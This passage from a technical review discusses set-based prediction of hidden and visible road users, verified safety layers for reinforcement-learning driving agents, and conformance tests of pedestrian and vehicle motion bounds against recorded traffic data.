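The prediction then uses the remaining cells instead of the full range of speeds. In a simulated merge from a side road, almost all cells had disappeared after about 3.5 seconds, and the ego agent could go. At an intersection where a slow car blocked the view, this took about 2.5 seconds. In both cases, the ego agent braked less than with the method by Orzechowski and colleagues.

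Tracking helps only if the ego agent can watch both ends of the hidden stretch. If one end lies beyond the field of view, new vehicles can enter unnoticed at any speed, and the method has to keep adding them. Around the corner of a building, it therefore gives the same result as the worst-case assumption. It is mainly useful for small gaps in the view, such as those behind trees, poles and other cars.

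Wang and colleagues tested the coverage with 1,000 simulated vehicles in each of three scenes. The vehicles accelerated at random, and the cells covered every vehicle that was still hidden. The test is a useful check of the implementation, but the vehicles stayed within the acceleration limits that the method assumes, and random accelerations rarely produce extreme behaviour.

The limits are also much tighter than SPOT's 8 m/s², so they can exclude a car that is really there. Suppose a car standing at the far end of a hidden stretch accelerates at 5 m/s² for two seconds. It is then 10 metres along the stretch and moving at 10 m/s. Under the limit of 3 m/s², any vehicle at that speed must have covered at least 14 metres in those two seconds. If both ends are in view, no remaining cell contains the car, whereas the full phantom would have included it. Wider limits would fix this but remove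 fewer cells.

In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) estimate how much past observations help in ordinary traffic. In eight recorded scenes, they sampled possible hidden vehicles and pedestrians and discarded those that could not have stayed out of sight. Using 20 past frames instead of one reduced the number of possible starting positions by 18% on average. Sampling is good enough for their aim of finding dangerous test cases, but not for a guarantee, because the search discards a possible hidden road user if none of the sampled histories leads to its position.

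Other recent work changes how the ego agent plans around phantoms. Nyberg and colleagues combine tracking with a planner that accounts for what the ego agent will be able to see later. The planner optimises for the likely case that no hidden road user appears, and keeps a safe response ready in case one does. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) converts the reachable sets of phantom vehicles into speed limits for the ego agent.

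### Learned predictions of hidden road users

A neural network can also estimate where hidden road users are. In *Don't double it*, Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026) criticise worst-case methods, including the 2020 version of SPOT, as overly cautious. They argue that in dense traffic, a car using these methods may get stuck or behave so unpredictably that it becomes a danger.

The MatchInformer network receives one second of observed traffic and the road layout. It covers the hidden areas with a grid of points 1.5 metres apart and estimates whether there is a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian or nobody at each point. It also predicts where any road users will go over the next four seconds. An earlier network, SceneInformer, often marked many points for a single car. To prevent this, MatchInformer's training assigns each real road user to exactly one predicted point.

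Rothenhäusler and colleagues measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for random guessing. It suits this task because almost all points are empty, so a network that always predicted that a point was empty would be right most of the time. With a tolerance of 2 metres, MatchInformer scored between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on how much of the view was blocked. SceneInformer scored between 0.18 and 0.27.

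These scores are a clear improvement, but they are still far from 1, and the network offers no guarantee for any single case. In one published example, both networks correctly place a car that was visible earlier but miss a second car that had never been in view. A phantom would have covered the second car, provided that it obeyed the rules. A safety layer therefore cannot treat a low probability from the network as proof that a lane is empty. The estimates could still be useful for the long-term plan, where a mistake only makes the drive slower and less comfortable as long as SPOT or a similar method checks the next few seconds.

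## Driving agents restricted to verified manoeuvres

SPOT predicts the regions that other road users can reach. To restrict what the ego agent may do, a safety layer has to compare these regions with the agent's plans before every decision. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff built an early agent with such a layer in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020). It drives on a motorway and has to reach a goal area without causing a collision. Krasowski and Althoff later helped build a second agent for city intersections, where the same kind of guarantee had much greater drawbacks.

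### From four actions to a mask

The motorway agent has four high-level actions: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, continue in its lane, or stay in its lane under a verified adaptive cruise control. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead, and this version has been proven to remain safe indefinitely. The layer uses it only when no other action passes the check, so the policy normally chooses among the other three.

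The policy receives sixteen numbers. Twelve are the distances and relative speeds of up to six surrounding vehicles within 150 metres, and the rest describe the ego agent's own motion and its distance to the goal. Before each choice, the layer goes through the following steps:

1. It removes pointless actions, such as a change to the left from the leftmost lane.
2. It turns each remaining action into a trajectory. A planner generates candidates of up to 2.7 seconds with different durations, final speeds and lateral positions, discards those that the car cannot physically follow, and picks the best of the rest. A lane change takes 2 seconds.
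3. It appends braking at full force to the end of the trajectory.
4. It compares the space that the ego agent would cover with the occupancies from SPOT, one time interval after another. The action fails if they overlap.
5. It enters a 1 in the mask for each action that passed and a 0 for each that failed.

The ego agent never drives the appended braking trajectory, which is there only to rule out an inevitable collision state at the end of the planned 2.7 seconds. If all three actions fail, the cruise control takes over.

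The mask then has to reach the policy, which assigns a probability yᵢ to each action i. To draw an action at random with these probabilities, the program picks the action with the largest value of

log yᵢ − log(−log uᵢ),

where each uᵢ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The mask multiplies uᵢ by 0 for a failed action. The second term then becomes minus infinity, and the action cannot win however highly the policy rates it.

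Krasowski and colleagues argue that masking leaves the learning rule of proximal policy optimization (PPO) unchanged. This standard algorithm compares how likely the chosen action is under the new and old policies, and limits how far the two may differ. The argument is incomplete, because masking can change the result of this comparison. For example, if the old policy gives left, straight and right the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new one gives them 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24, then going straight has become 20% more likely without the mask. If the mask removes the left lane change, the agent goes straight with a probability of 0.6 under both policies. This difference can affect how well the agent learns, but it doesn't affect safety.

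### A safe distance of 37 metres

The agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision. It also receives smaller rewards for getting closer, and a penalty that grows as its gap to another car falls below the safe distance

d = (v² − u²) / (2b) + vρ.

This is the braking formula from the first worked example, with no acceleration during the response time and the same braking rate for both cars. Krasowski and colleagues set the braking rate b to 11.5 m/s², based on midsize cars such as the BMW 320i, and the response time ρ to 0.32 seconds. If the car behind drives at v = 35 m/s and the car ahead at u = 25 m/s, the first term is 600/23 = 26.1 metres and the second is 11.2 metres, so the safe distance is about 37 metres.

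At equal speeds the first term is zero and 11.2 metres are enough, which is much closer than most people would follow at 126 km/h. The safe distance also depends heavily on the brakes. In the example, it rises to 49 metres if both cars can brake at only 8 m/s², and to 61 metres if only the car behind has the weaker brakes. Assuming a high limit is cautious when predicting what other cars can do, but it may overstate how hard the ego agent itself can brake.

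### Results on recorded motorway traffic

The experiments use highD, a dataset of vehicle tracks that a drone recorded above German motorways at six locations. Krasowski and colleagues cut 5.1 hours of this traffic into scenarios of about 12.5 seconds. In each scenario, they replaced one vehicle with the ego agent, whose goal is the place where that vehicle was at the end of the recording. They used a random 80% of the scenarios for training and the other 20% for testing.

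The researchers trained two kinds of neural network, each with and without the safety layer. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) uses only the current state, whereas a long short-term memory network (LSTM) also retains information from earlier steps.

| Agent in the test scenarios | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without the layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| MLP without the layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
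| LSTM with the layer | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| MLP with the layer | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The layer removed the collisions but lowered the share of goals reached by 7.5 percentage points for the LSTM and almost 22 for the MLP. Krasowski and colleagues suspect that the LSTM does better because it can detect how other vehicles accelerate. They say the protected agents reach the goal about as well as the unprotected ones, which is a fair description of the LSTM but overstates how well the MLP did.

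All four agents drove at almost the same average speeds as the recorded drivers, so slow driving does not explain the missed goals. The protected agents never fell below the safe distance. The human drivers sometimes did, and the unprotected agents did so more than the humans.

### What "no collisions" means here

The surrounding cars replay their recorded tracks and do not react to the ego agent. If the agent slows down in front of a car whose real driver had no reason to brake, the replayed car hits it from behind. Krasowski and colleagues excluded scenarios with collisions that the ego agent did not cause, so the 0% covers only collisions that it caused, which matches the definition of legal safety.

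A later experiment indicates how common the excluded cases can be. Wang and Althoff sent random actions through a newer safety layer in 2,816 highD scenarios of 40 seconds each. Other vehicles caused a collision in 11.5% of the scenarios. In another 16.5%, the layer found no safe trajectory along the road from the starting state, and Wang and Althoff removed these scenarios before training. Random actions include much needless braking, so a trained agent probably gets hit less often.

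Leaving out the rear-end collisions is reasonable, because most real drivers would have braked. But a replay cannot show which of them would have braked in time, or how they would have responded to an agent that drives unlike a human.

The zero count of collisions against the ego agent is still some evidence. The tracks come from real people, so a car leaving its predicted region at a bad moment could have caused such a collision, as could a bug in the code, but neither did. For rare events, though, this is weak evidence compared with the proof. The review *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) considers collision rates insufficient to show that a learned planner stays safe under rare or adversarial conditions, and still lists verification as a critical open challenge.

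### Training with the layer and driving without it

Krasowski and colleagues also swapped the conditions, testing each agent in the mode in which it had not trained.

| | Tested without the layer | Tested with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the layer | Collisions in 1.3% (LSTM) and 0.8% (MLP) | No collisions, goal reached in about 87% |
| Trained with the layer | Collisions in 23% (LSTM) and 27% (MLP) | No collisions, goal reached in 87.5% (LSTM) and 75.4% (MLP) |

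The agents trained with a safety layer were by far the most dangerous once it was removed. They had never been in a situation that led to a high penalty, so they had not learned to avoid one. The layer therefore has to stay on after training, and if it fails in operation, the agent will drive worse than one trained without it.

Agents trained without the layer reached 95.0% (LSTM) and 97.1% (MLP) of goals when tested without it, and about 87% when tested with it. With the layer added for the test, they did as well as the LSTM trained with it and better than the MLP trained with it. If training takes place in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, the layer can apparently be left out until deployment.

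Training with the layer needs fewer steps, one million instead of three million, but each step takes much longer because the layer has to plan and check a trajectory for every action rather than only for the chosen one. The average step took 5.46 seconds with the layer and 0.112 seconds without it. These times differ by a factor of about 49, but the paper gives a factor of 16 for the extra computing time. The two factors would agree if the 16 refers to the whole training, since the protected agents needed only a third as many steps.

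### Does a safety layer limit what an agent can learn?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent which trains and operates with a perfect safety filter can, in the limit, collect as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety limits. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The learning algorithm needs no information about the filter, because the filter acts as part of the environment.

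The theorem compares against the best safe policy. An unprotected agent may still get more reward by taking risks, so the motorway agents' lost goals do not contradict the theorem. Some of the loss may also come from the layer itself, which is far from perfect in this sense. It checks a handful of manoeuvres and uses over-approximated regions, so it rejects some safe actions.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot that either drives to a goal among pillars or drives in circles inside a square wall. One of their filters simulates each action followed by a fallback manoeuvre and allows the action only if the robot reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs per task, and the final rewards matched or exceeded those of unprotected agents. The pillars and walls never moved, so the filter did not need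 to predict the motion of obstacles.

Two other papers report clearer benefits from training with a safety filter than the motorway experiment found. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig report that it improved final performance and reduced chattering, in which a policy keeps proposing actions that the filter keeps overriding. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which describes robots trained for a touchdown game, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger the filter.

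The difference probably arises because the motorway agent uses a mask. If its highest-ranked action fails the check, the policy selects another from the verified actions, and this second choice is usually sensible. A filter that overrides a continuous steering command replaces it with one the policy did not select, and a policy that was not trained with the filter may keep issuing the same command. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same driving task.

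### Continuous actions and the time for one check

Wang and Althoff replaced the short list of manoeuvres with continuous control. Their policy outputs a trajectory of control inputs, and the layer looks for the closest trajectory that avoids all predicted occupancies for 2 seconds and ends in a state from which the car can stay safe. On highD, the protected agent caused no collisions during training, never left the road, and learned much faster than the unprotected one. The unprotected agent crashed or drove off the road almost constantly for the first third of its training.

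Wang and Althoff also compared their layer with one based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a car may approach the edge of a safe set. The barrier-function layer assumes that the cars ahead will brake as hard as they can in their own lanes. This works for a horizon of 0.4 seconds, but over one second it fails to account for a car that changes lanes. The share of unsafe runs grew as they lengthened the horizon, but stayed at zero with set-based prediction.

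One check took 473 milliseconds on average, including 185 for predicting the other vehicles. The agent is supposed to replan every 400 milliseconds, so this version was slightly too slow for a real car. Wang and Althoff expect to save time by removing the Python parts of the program.

### Why the agent is cautious in dense traffic

Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that their agent drives more cautiously than people do, especially when the motorway is full. They attribute this to the predicted occupancies, which leave comparatively little free space between the cars. After 2.7 seconds, SPOT's default acceleration limit alone allows another car to be up to 29 metres ahead of or behind the position it would reach at constant speed. The engine limit and the traffic rules reduce this distance, but the predicted occupancies can still cover a gap that a human driver would use.

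In dense traffic, a driver signals and edges over, relying on the car behind to make room. Set-based prediction allows for the car behind not cooperating, as far as the rules permit, so the agent has to wait for a gap that needs no cooperation. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a traffic simulator could predict such interactions to some extent. They also point out that assuming wider physical limits than necessary adds to the problem, and recommend checking the limits against data.

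*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) uses a safety layer that simulates the ego agent's action and checks whether it would collide with surrounding vehicles if they moved as predicted, rather than considering every motion they could make. This gives the agent more opportunities to merge but does not guarantee safety.

### The same idea at city intersections

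Stopping behind the car ahead is usually safe on a motorway, where all cars drive in the same direction, but at an intersection paths cross, and a car that stops halfway may block someone else's lane. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff therefore gave the urban agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* two fail-safe manoeuvres. It can brake at full force to a standstill, or accelerate at full force until it has left the intersection and then brake.

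The agent has 63 regular actions, which combine three lane choices, three directions at the next intersection and seven accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s². The fail-safe manoeuvre is the 64th action. The agent normally chooses a new action every 0.4 seconds. The layer attaches each fail-safe manoeuvre in turn to each meaningful action and runs two checks on each combination.

The first check covers the lane, using invariably safe braking sets. Each set contains every combination of position and speed at which, at a given time, the ego agent obeys the speed limit and keeps at least the safe distance from the predicted region of the car ahead. The entire planned motion, including the fail-safe manoeuvre, must stay inside these sets. For a lane change, the check also covers all vehicles in the new lane. The sets exclude states that are safe only because the car could swerve, so they are smaller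 than necessary but quick to compute.

The second check concerns the intersection. The layer finds the conflict zone, where the ego agent's lane overlaps with the lanes another vehicle might take. It uses SPOT to determine when that vehicle could first reach the zone, and treats the zone as blocked from then on. For example, a car 40 metres from the zone and driving at 10 m/s would arrive after 4 seconds at constant speed, but could arrive after 2.6 seconds if it can accelerate at 8 m/s² up to 60 km/h. The ego agent must therefore clear the zone within 2.6 seconds or stay out of it.

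Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested the agent on about 4,800 scenarios from three intersections in Aachen. The tracks come from inD, a collection of recorded urban traffic, and 30% of them were reserved for testing. The table shows the share of test scenarios in which the agent reached the goal, with the share of collisions it caused in brackets.

| Checks in use | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
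|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Intersection only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

Only the two checks together removed all collisions, but the agent then missed the goal in more than 70% of the scenarios. At the first two intersections, the agent reached the goal more often with the lane check alone than with no check. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this to the agent having fewer and safer actions to learn from. The opposite happened at the third intersection, but it has fewer than 300 test scenarios, and the difference in collisions there, about seven against four, could easily be chance.

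In her dissertation, Krasowski explains that most of the lost performance comes from waiting. The intersection check ignores right of way, so the ego agent assumes that any approaching car might not yield and stops until the intersection is certain to be free. Because the recordings are short, an agent that would have reached the goal a little later counts as having missed it. Krasowski and colleagues also blame cautious parameters and expect that adding urban traffic rules to the verification would help. SPOT's priority rules are an obvious candidate for this addition.

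The figure of zero also applies only under limited conditions. Krasowski and colleagues removed all pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings and assumed that the ego agent detects every vehicle exactly, with nothing hidden from view. They left out scenarios that began in an unsafe state or with a car appearing close to the ego agent. They also excluded a fourth, more complex intersection, where the protected agent mostly stood still because the check did not account for signs and traffic lights.

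### What newer work has added

Research since 2025 has changed several parts of the design of these early agents. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) replaces the learned policy with a large language model. The model receives a written description of the traffic and returns a ranked list of manoeuvres, such as "accelerate" combined with "right lane". A reachability analysis checks them in order until it finds one that the car can carry out without touching the predicted occupancies. If none passes, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

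In one example, the car approaches an intersection at 7.7 m/s and the user has asked it to drive faster. The model's first two suggestions, both involving a change to the right lane, fail because of the car ahead. Slowing down in the current lane passes the collision check with set-based prediction but fails once the formalised traffic rules are added, because the car is too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car therefore brakes to a standstill.

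Lin and colleagues also ran the framework on 800 recorded urban scenarios. In 99.8% of them, at least one of the model's top three suggestions was safe. For this figure, they checked the suggestions against the recorded motion of the other vehicles, which a car on the road could not know in advance. The figure measures how sensible the suggestions are, and checking them against every motion the other vehicles might make would reject more of them.

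*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem that safety layers are hard for people to read. For a simulated two-lane motorway, it condenses a precomputed layer of size 3,553 into a decision tree of size 113 and smaller trees that give an overview. The layer enforces a fixed distance of 20 metres. According to the formula for the motorway agent, 20 metres is enough at 35 m/s only if the car ahead is at most 3 m/s slower, so this fixed rule would not carry over to real traffic.

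Most safety layers also ignore the task when they replace an action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) presents a layer that looks for a replacement that still leads to the goal. The Dyna-Q learning algorithm keeps a table of the expected reward for every action in every state, and a model of the environment in which it can practise. If the layer cannot verify that the planned actions are safe for the next N steps, it copies the part of the table around the agent and updates this copy by practising in the model, with unsafe actions already corrected. It then picks the next action from the updated copy.

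The experiments use grids of 6 by 6 or 7 by 7 cells. In the first experiment, new obstacles block the route that the agent learned in training. A layer that only stops the agent leaves it standing there forever. With N = 1, the agent finds a way around and needs about 6% more steps than the shortest route. In the second experiment, a gate stays closed until the third step. With N = 1, the agent first turns towards a detour, then comes back when the gate opens. It needs 6% more steps than the optimum, averaged over several starting cells. An agent that stops and waits does slightly better here, but only because the gate opens soon.

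Only the gate moves on these grids, and Jin and colleagues do not claim optimality for moving obstacles. They explain that the layer would then need to over-approximate the set of cells an obstacle could occupy. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid.

TUM's *Provably Safe Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), an announcement for a master's thesis, describes a framework that combines learned action masking with verified fail-safe manoeuvres and is meant to stay safe when conditions change. The framework has so far run only on abstract benchmark tasks, and the thesis is to extend it to driving.

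## Testing predictions against recorded vehicles and pedestrians

SPOT's guarantee depends on assumed limits, such as 8 m/s² for a car's acceleration and 2 m/s for a pedestrian's speed. Tyre grip roughly limits a car's acceleration, but no comparable law limits how abruptly a pedestrian can change course. Engineers therefore compare their predictions with recordings of real traffic.

### How a conformance test works

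The comparison tests for reachset conformance, which means that at every point in time, the model's reachable set contains every position the real system can take. The test goes through a recording in these steps:

1. Pick a moment in the recording and read off a person's position and velocity.
2. Predict the person's region from that state, as the safety layer would in operation.
3. Check whether the recorded position lies inside the region at every later time step, up to the prediction horizon.
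4. Repeat this from other moments and for everyone in the recording.
5. If any recorded position lies outside, enlarge the bounds and start again.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) automates the last step by using optimisation to find the smallest reachable sets that still contain all measurements. The method can also estimate unknown parameters of the model, or even its equations.

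Reachset conformance requires only that each recorded position of the person lies in the region predicted for that time, even if no single motion of the model reproduces the whole path. This requirement is enough to rule out collisions because the safety layer also compares regions one time step at a time.

As Lützow and Althoff point out, a finite number of measurements can confirm conformance only for those measurements. A predicted region that covers the whole street would also pass every time, so checking whether a region is needlessly large requires a separate test. Althoff and Magdici did this with a detailed simulation of a BMW 320i, including its suspension and tyres. A search algorithm steered the simulated car to as many different positions as it could within three seconds. In every time interval, the car came close to the edges of the predicted region, so the region was not much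 larger than necessary. The search took about ten hours, so it could not replace the prediction in a moving car.

### A walking model for mobile robots

Safety standards for robots usually assume that a person may walk towards the robot at full speed at any moment. The robot must therefore keep a fixed circle around itself clear, which is unworkable in a crowd. In *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments* (2017), Liu, Roehm and colleagues instead use each person's current velocity to predict the region that person may occupy. Before every command, their safety layer checks that the robot could still stop before entering any of these regions, which gives passive safety.

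The model treats a pedestrian as a point with an acceleration of at most 0.6 m/s² and a speed of at most 2.0 m/s. The prediction horizon is 1.6 seconds, longer than the robot ever needs to stop. In that time, the acceleration limit allows a person to end up to 0.77 metres from where they would be at constant velocity. With only the speed limit, they could be up to 3.2 metres from where they started. The layer enlarges the region further to allow for the person's body and for measurement errors of 0.1 metres and 0.1 m/s.

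The speed limit comes from a machine safety standard and is roughly the speed at which people switch from walking to running. For the acceleration limit, Liu and colleagues used a video of a Zurich street with labelled pedestrian positions. They computed accelerations from the recorded velocities, smoothed them, and chose a conservative value of 0.6 m/s².

The conformance test on the same video covered 420 pedestrians and 20,084 test cases, of which 19,843 passed (98.80%). In 229 of the 241 failures, the person was moving faster than 2 m/s, and in the other 12 the person changed direction too sharply. With about 48 test cases per pedestrian, a few runners could account for most of the failures. The 12 sharp turns are more surprising, since the acceleration limit came from the same recordings. Smoothing may explain them because it removes short peaks.

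Liu and colleagues conclude that the model holds only for people who walk and do not turn abruptly. They consider this acceptable in a closed environment such as a factory, where the operator can set rules for how people move. For other places, they suggest larger bounds or a more cautious model that takes over when someone starts to run.

The benefit was measured in a simulated hall, where the robot had to cover about 23 metres through a stream of 25 or 60 pedestrians. The table gives the average time in seconds over ten runs. The times in the middle column are based on Bouraine and colleagues' assumption that people may move at top speed in any direction.

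| Robot's direction and crowd | Fixed safety circle | Top speed in any direction | Current velocity and bounded acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the stream, 25 people | 37.9 | 34.3 | 22.4 |
| Across the stream, 25 people | 35.7 | 40.0 | 26.3 |
| Against the stream, 25 people | 74.8 | 116.1 | 52.3 |
| With the stream, 60 people | 96.0 | 108.0 | 26.0 |
| Across the stream, 60 people | 76.9 | 114.2 | 37.8 |
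| Against the stream, 60 people | 251.5 | 519.5 | 159.2 |

The tighter prediction helped most when the robot moved along with a dense crowd, because the robot could follow people walking away from it. Moving against a dense crowd, it still averaged only 0.15 m/s. Under all three assumptions, the robot never hit anyone while it was moving, but this is weak evidence for the bounds, since the simulated pedestrians tried to avoid it.

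The gain depends on the low acceleration limit. At 2 m/s², the radius after 1.6 seconds would be 2.56 metres instead of 0.77, and most of the advantage over the 3.2-metre circle would be gone. Koschi and Althoff chose this higher value when they let a safety layer control a real BMW in a car park in November 2018. The car drove at only 2 m/s, so the larger regions were acceptable. It stopped in front of a pedestrian who was blocking its path and continued once the person walked away.

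### The same street without a single escape

A year after Liu and colleagues' work, *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues, 2018) tested a prediction with the same two bounds on 389 pedestrians from the Zurich video and 11 recorded from a moving car. All 400 stayed inside their predicted regions for the full two seconds of each prediction.

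In the earlier test 1.2% of the cases failed, and in the later test none did. This may be because the later method raises a bound when it measures a higher value, which gives a runner a larger region from the start. The later test may also have left out the runners, because it was meant for people who only walk and included 31 fewer people from the video.

The margins for measurement error were wider too. For the Zurich video, Koschi and colleagues allowed an error of up to 0.5 radians (29 degrees) in a person's heading. This alone lets someone walking at 1.4 m/s end up 1.3 metres to either side within two seconds, more than the 1.2 metres that the acceleration limit allows. For the pedestrians recorded from the car, the margin for speed was up to 1.5 m/s, or three metres over two seconds. The test supports the bounds and margins together, but it doesn't show that 0.6 m/s² is a safe limit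 when the measurements are precise.

The test also left out the traffic rules mentioned in the paper's title. These rules confine the predicted pedestrian to pavements and permitted crossings, apart from a narrow strip along the edge of the road and the area needed to stop. Koschi and colleagues checked only the region derived from the speed and acceleration limits, and they leave validating the rules to future work.

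### What zero escapes can establish

Althoff and Magdici ran the corresponding test for vehicles. They used recordings from eight cameras covering a 600-metre stretch of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles between 7:50 and 8:35 a.m. on a day in June 2005. None of the 1,074 vehicles left its predicted region within two seconds.

How much this proves is a question of statistics. If a share p of all vehicles would leave their regions, the probability that n independently chosen vehicles all stay inside is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest escape rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

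p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.28% for the 1,074 vehicles and 0.75% for the 400 pedestrians. The true rates could be far lower, but the tests are too small to show it. If a car meets a thousand vehicles in a day, two or three of them could still leave their predicted regions. Showing that fewer than one vehicle in a million does so would require testing about three million vehicles without a failure.

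Even these figures are valid only if the samples are independent and resemble the traffic in which the car will later drive. The 1,074 vehicles were all recorded on one road on one morning, and cars in a queue that brake for the same reason provide less information than the same number of cars picked at random. The recording, made in Los Angeles in June, included no intersections or snow. The test also used an acceleration limit of 10 m/s², which gives a disc with a radius of 20 metres after two seconds. SPOT's later default of 8 m/s² gives a radius of 16 metres, so the clean result may not apply to the tool as people now use it.

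The pedestrian test has the further problem that 389 of its 400 people come from the video that supplied the acceleration limit. Normally, a test on the data used for fitting is too favourable. How much it matters here depends on how many numbers the engineers fitted, as Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, show. Their method finds the smallest bounds that contain all n recordings. If it fits d bounds, the probability that more than a share ε of new cases escapes is at most

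Σ C(n, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i recordings out of n.

With one fitted bound, only the term (1 − ε)ⁿ remains, so the limit at 95% confidence is again about 3/n. Fitting a single number to the test data therefore does not raise the limit, provided that the recordings are independent. With two fitted bounds the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with four to about 7.8/n. For 400 pedestrians, these limits are 1.2% and 1.9%. If Koschi and colleagues chose their margins for measurement error based on how well the Zurich recordings fitted, the higher limits would be more appropriate.

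Lützow and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated pendulum with 2,400 randomly drawn sets of recordings. The models covered fewer new cases than guaranteed in 5 of the 2,400 sets, compared with the 24 allowed at the chosen confidence of 99%. Lützow and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated quadrotor and to recordings of an industrial robot, but not to people.

The formula requires the recordings to come from the same distribution as the data encountered in later use. This assumption is reasonable for a robot arm that repeats similar movements, but harder to defend for people who react to a learning agent.

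*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) uses recorded trajectories rather than a motion model to compute the region a pedestrian could reach, on the grounds that there is no consensus on how to model pedestrians. It uses only trajectories in which people behaved as the pedestrian is currently behaving, which is meant to keep the region from becoming too large. The result therefore also depends on whether the system recognises the current behaviour correctly.

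### Four drives between Unterschleißheim and Munich

Koschi and Althoff tested SPOT on public roads on 13 March 2019. A BMW 7 series drove four times along a 17-kilometre route between two BMW sites, on urban and rural roads with speed limits from 30 to 100 km/h. SPOT ran in the car and predicted 163,715 detected and 211,863 phantom road users over 29,818 replanning steps. With a horizon of two seconds, one step took 9.9 milliseconds on average.

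The authorities had not yet approved automated driving, so the researchers planned the trajectories afterwards, and the car never drove them. The planner found a safe trajectory in all but a few situations. This is good evidence that the predictions leave enough room to drive, but it doesn't show how other people would have reacted to the planned manoeuvres.

The table shows how often road users exceeded SPOT's bounds during the drives, measured as the share of detections for which SPOT had to widen or remove a bound. It also gives the average value of the bound afterwards.

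| Assumption | Default | Share widened or removed | Average new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 6.91% | 2.18 m/s² |
| Pedestrian speed | 2.0 m/s | 5.83% | 3.39 m/s |
| Cyclist acceleration | 3.5 m/s² | 0.59% | 4.57 m/s² |
| Cyclist stays on the modelled road | yes | 31.07% | removed |
| Vehicle acceleration | 8.0 m/s² | 0.03% | 9.50 m/s² |
| Vehicle speed relative to the limit | 120% | 0.21% | 143% |
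| Vehicle does not reverse | yes | 2.01% | removed |
| Vehicle keeps to permitted lanes | yes | 2.27% | removed |

The shares refer to 90,779 motor vehicles, 15,650 pedestrians and 4,770 cyclists. These counts probably include the same road users more than once, since the total is about 5.5 detections per replanning step, which suggests that SPOT counted everyone again at each step. One jogger in view for ten seconds could then add more than twenty violations.

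According to Koschi and Althoff, most of the violations came from imprecise measurements or an incomplete map, and the rest were real. They do not give separate figures for the two groups, but some values clearly belong to one. The highest new limit for a vehicle's acceleration was 15.14 m/s², which includes a safety allowance of 0.5 m/s². Ordinary tyres cannot produce the remaining 14.6 m/s², so the measurement must have been wrong. SPOT also treated almost a third of the cyclists as having left the road, often because the map had no lane for them.

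The pedestrian speeds are easier to believe, because the average new limit of 3.39 m/s is a jogging pace and people do jog along streets. Koschi and Althoff find their default values reasonable because the measured values are only slightly higher on average. The difference is slight for vehicles, but the average new limit for pedestrians is more than twice the default for acceleration and 70% above the default for speed.

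False violations make it harder for the planner to find a safe trajectory. Once SPOT treats a cyclist as off the road, only the acceleration disc limits the cyclist's predicted positions, and its radius reaches almost 16 metres after three seconds. In one recorded situation, the planner found no safe trajectory because such a cyclist was next to the car and the prediction also allowed an oncoming vehicle to turn across the car's lane, as the map gave no information about right of way.

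An obstacle can cause SPOT to widen a bound without leaving the predicted region. For example, a pedestrian who briefly accelerates at 1.5 m/s² may still be inside the region that SPOT predicted a second earlier. The table therefore shows how often the assumptions failed, but not how often the car would have been in danger.

### Is a guarantee for lawful behaviour worth having?

People speed, jaywalk and run red lights, so a guarantee that covers only lawful behaviour does not apply in some of the situations where pedestrians and drivers need it most. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, defends this restriction by comparing it with the alternatives. An ego agent that allowed for everything physically possible could not even pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because that car might swerve into its lane at any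 moment. If the agent considered only the most likely behaviour, a single unlikely action could make a collision unavoidable. Predicting all lawful behaviour is a compromise that still covers emergency braking, full acceleration and sudden lane changes.

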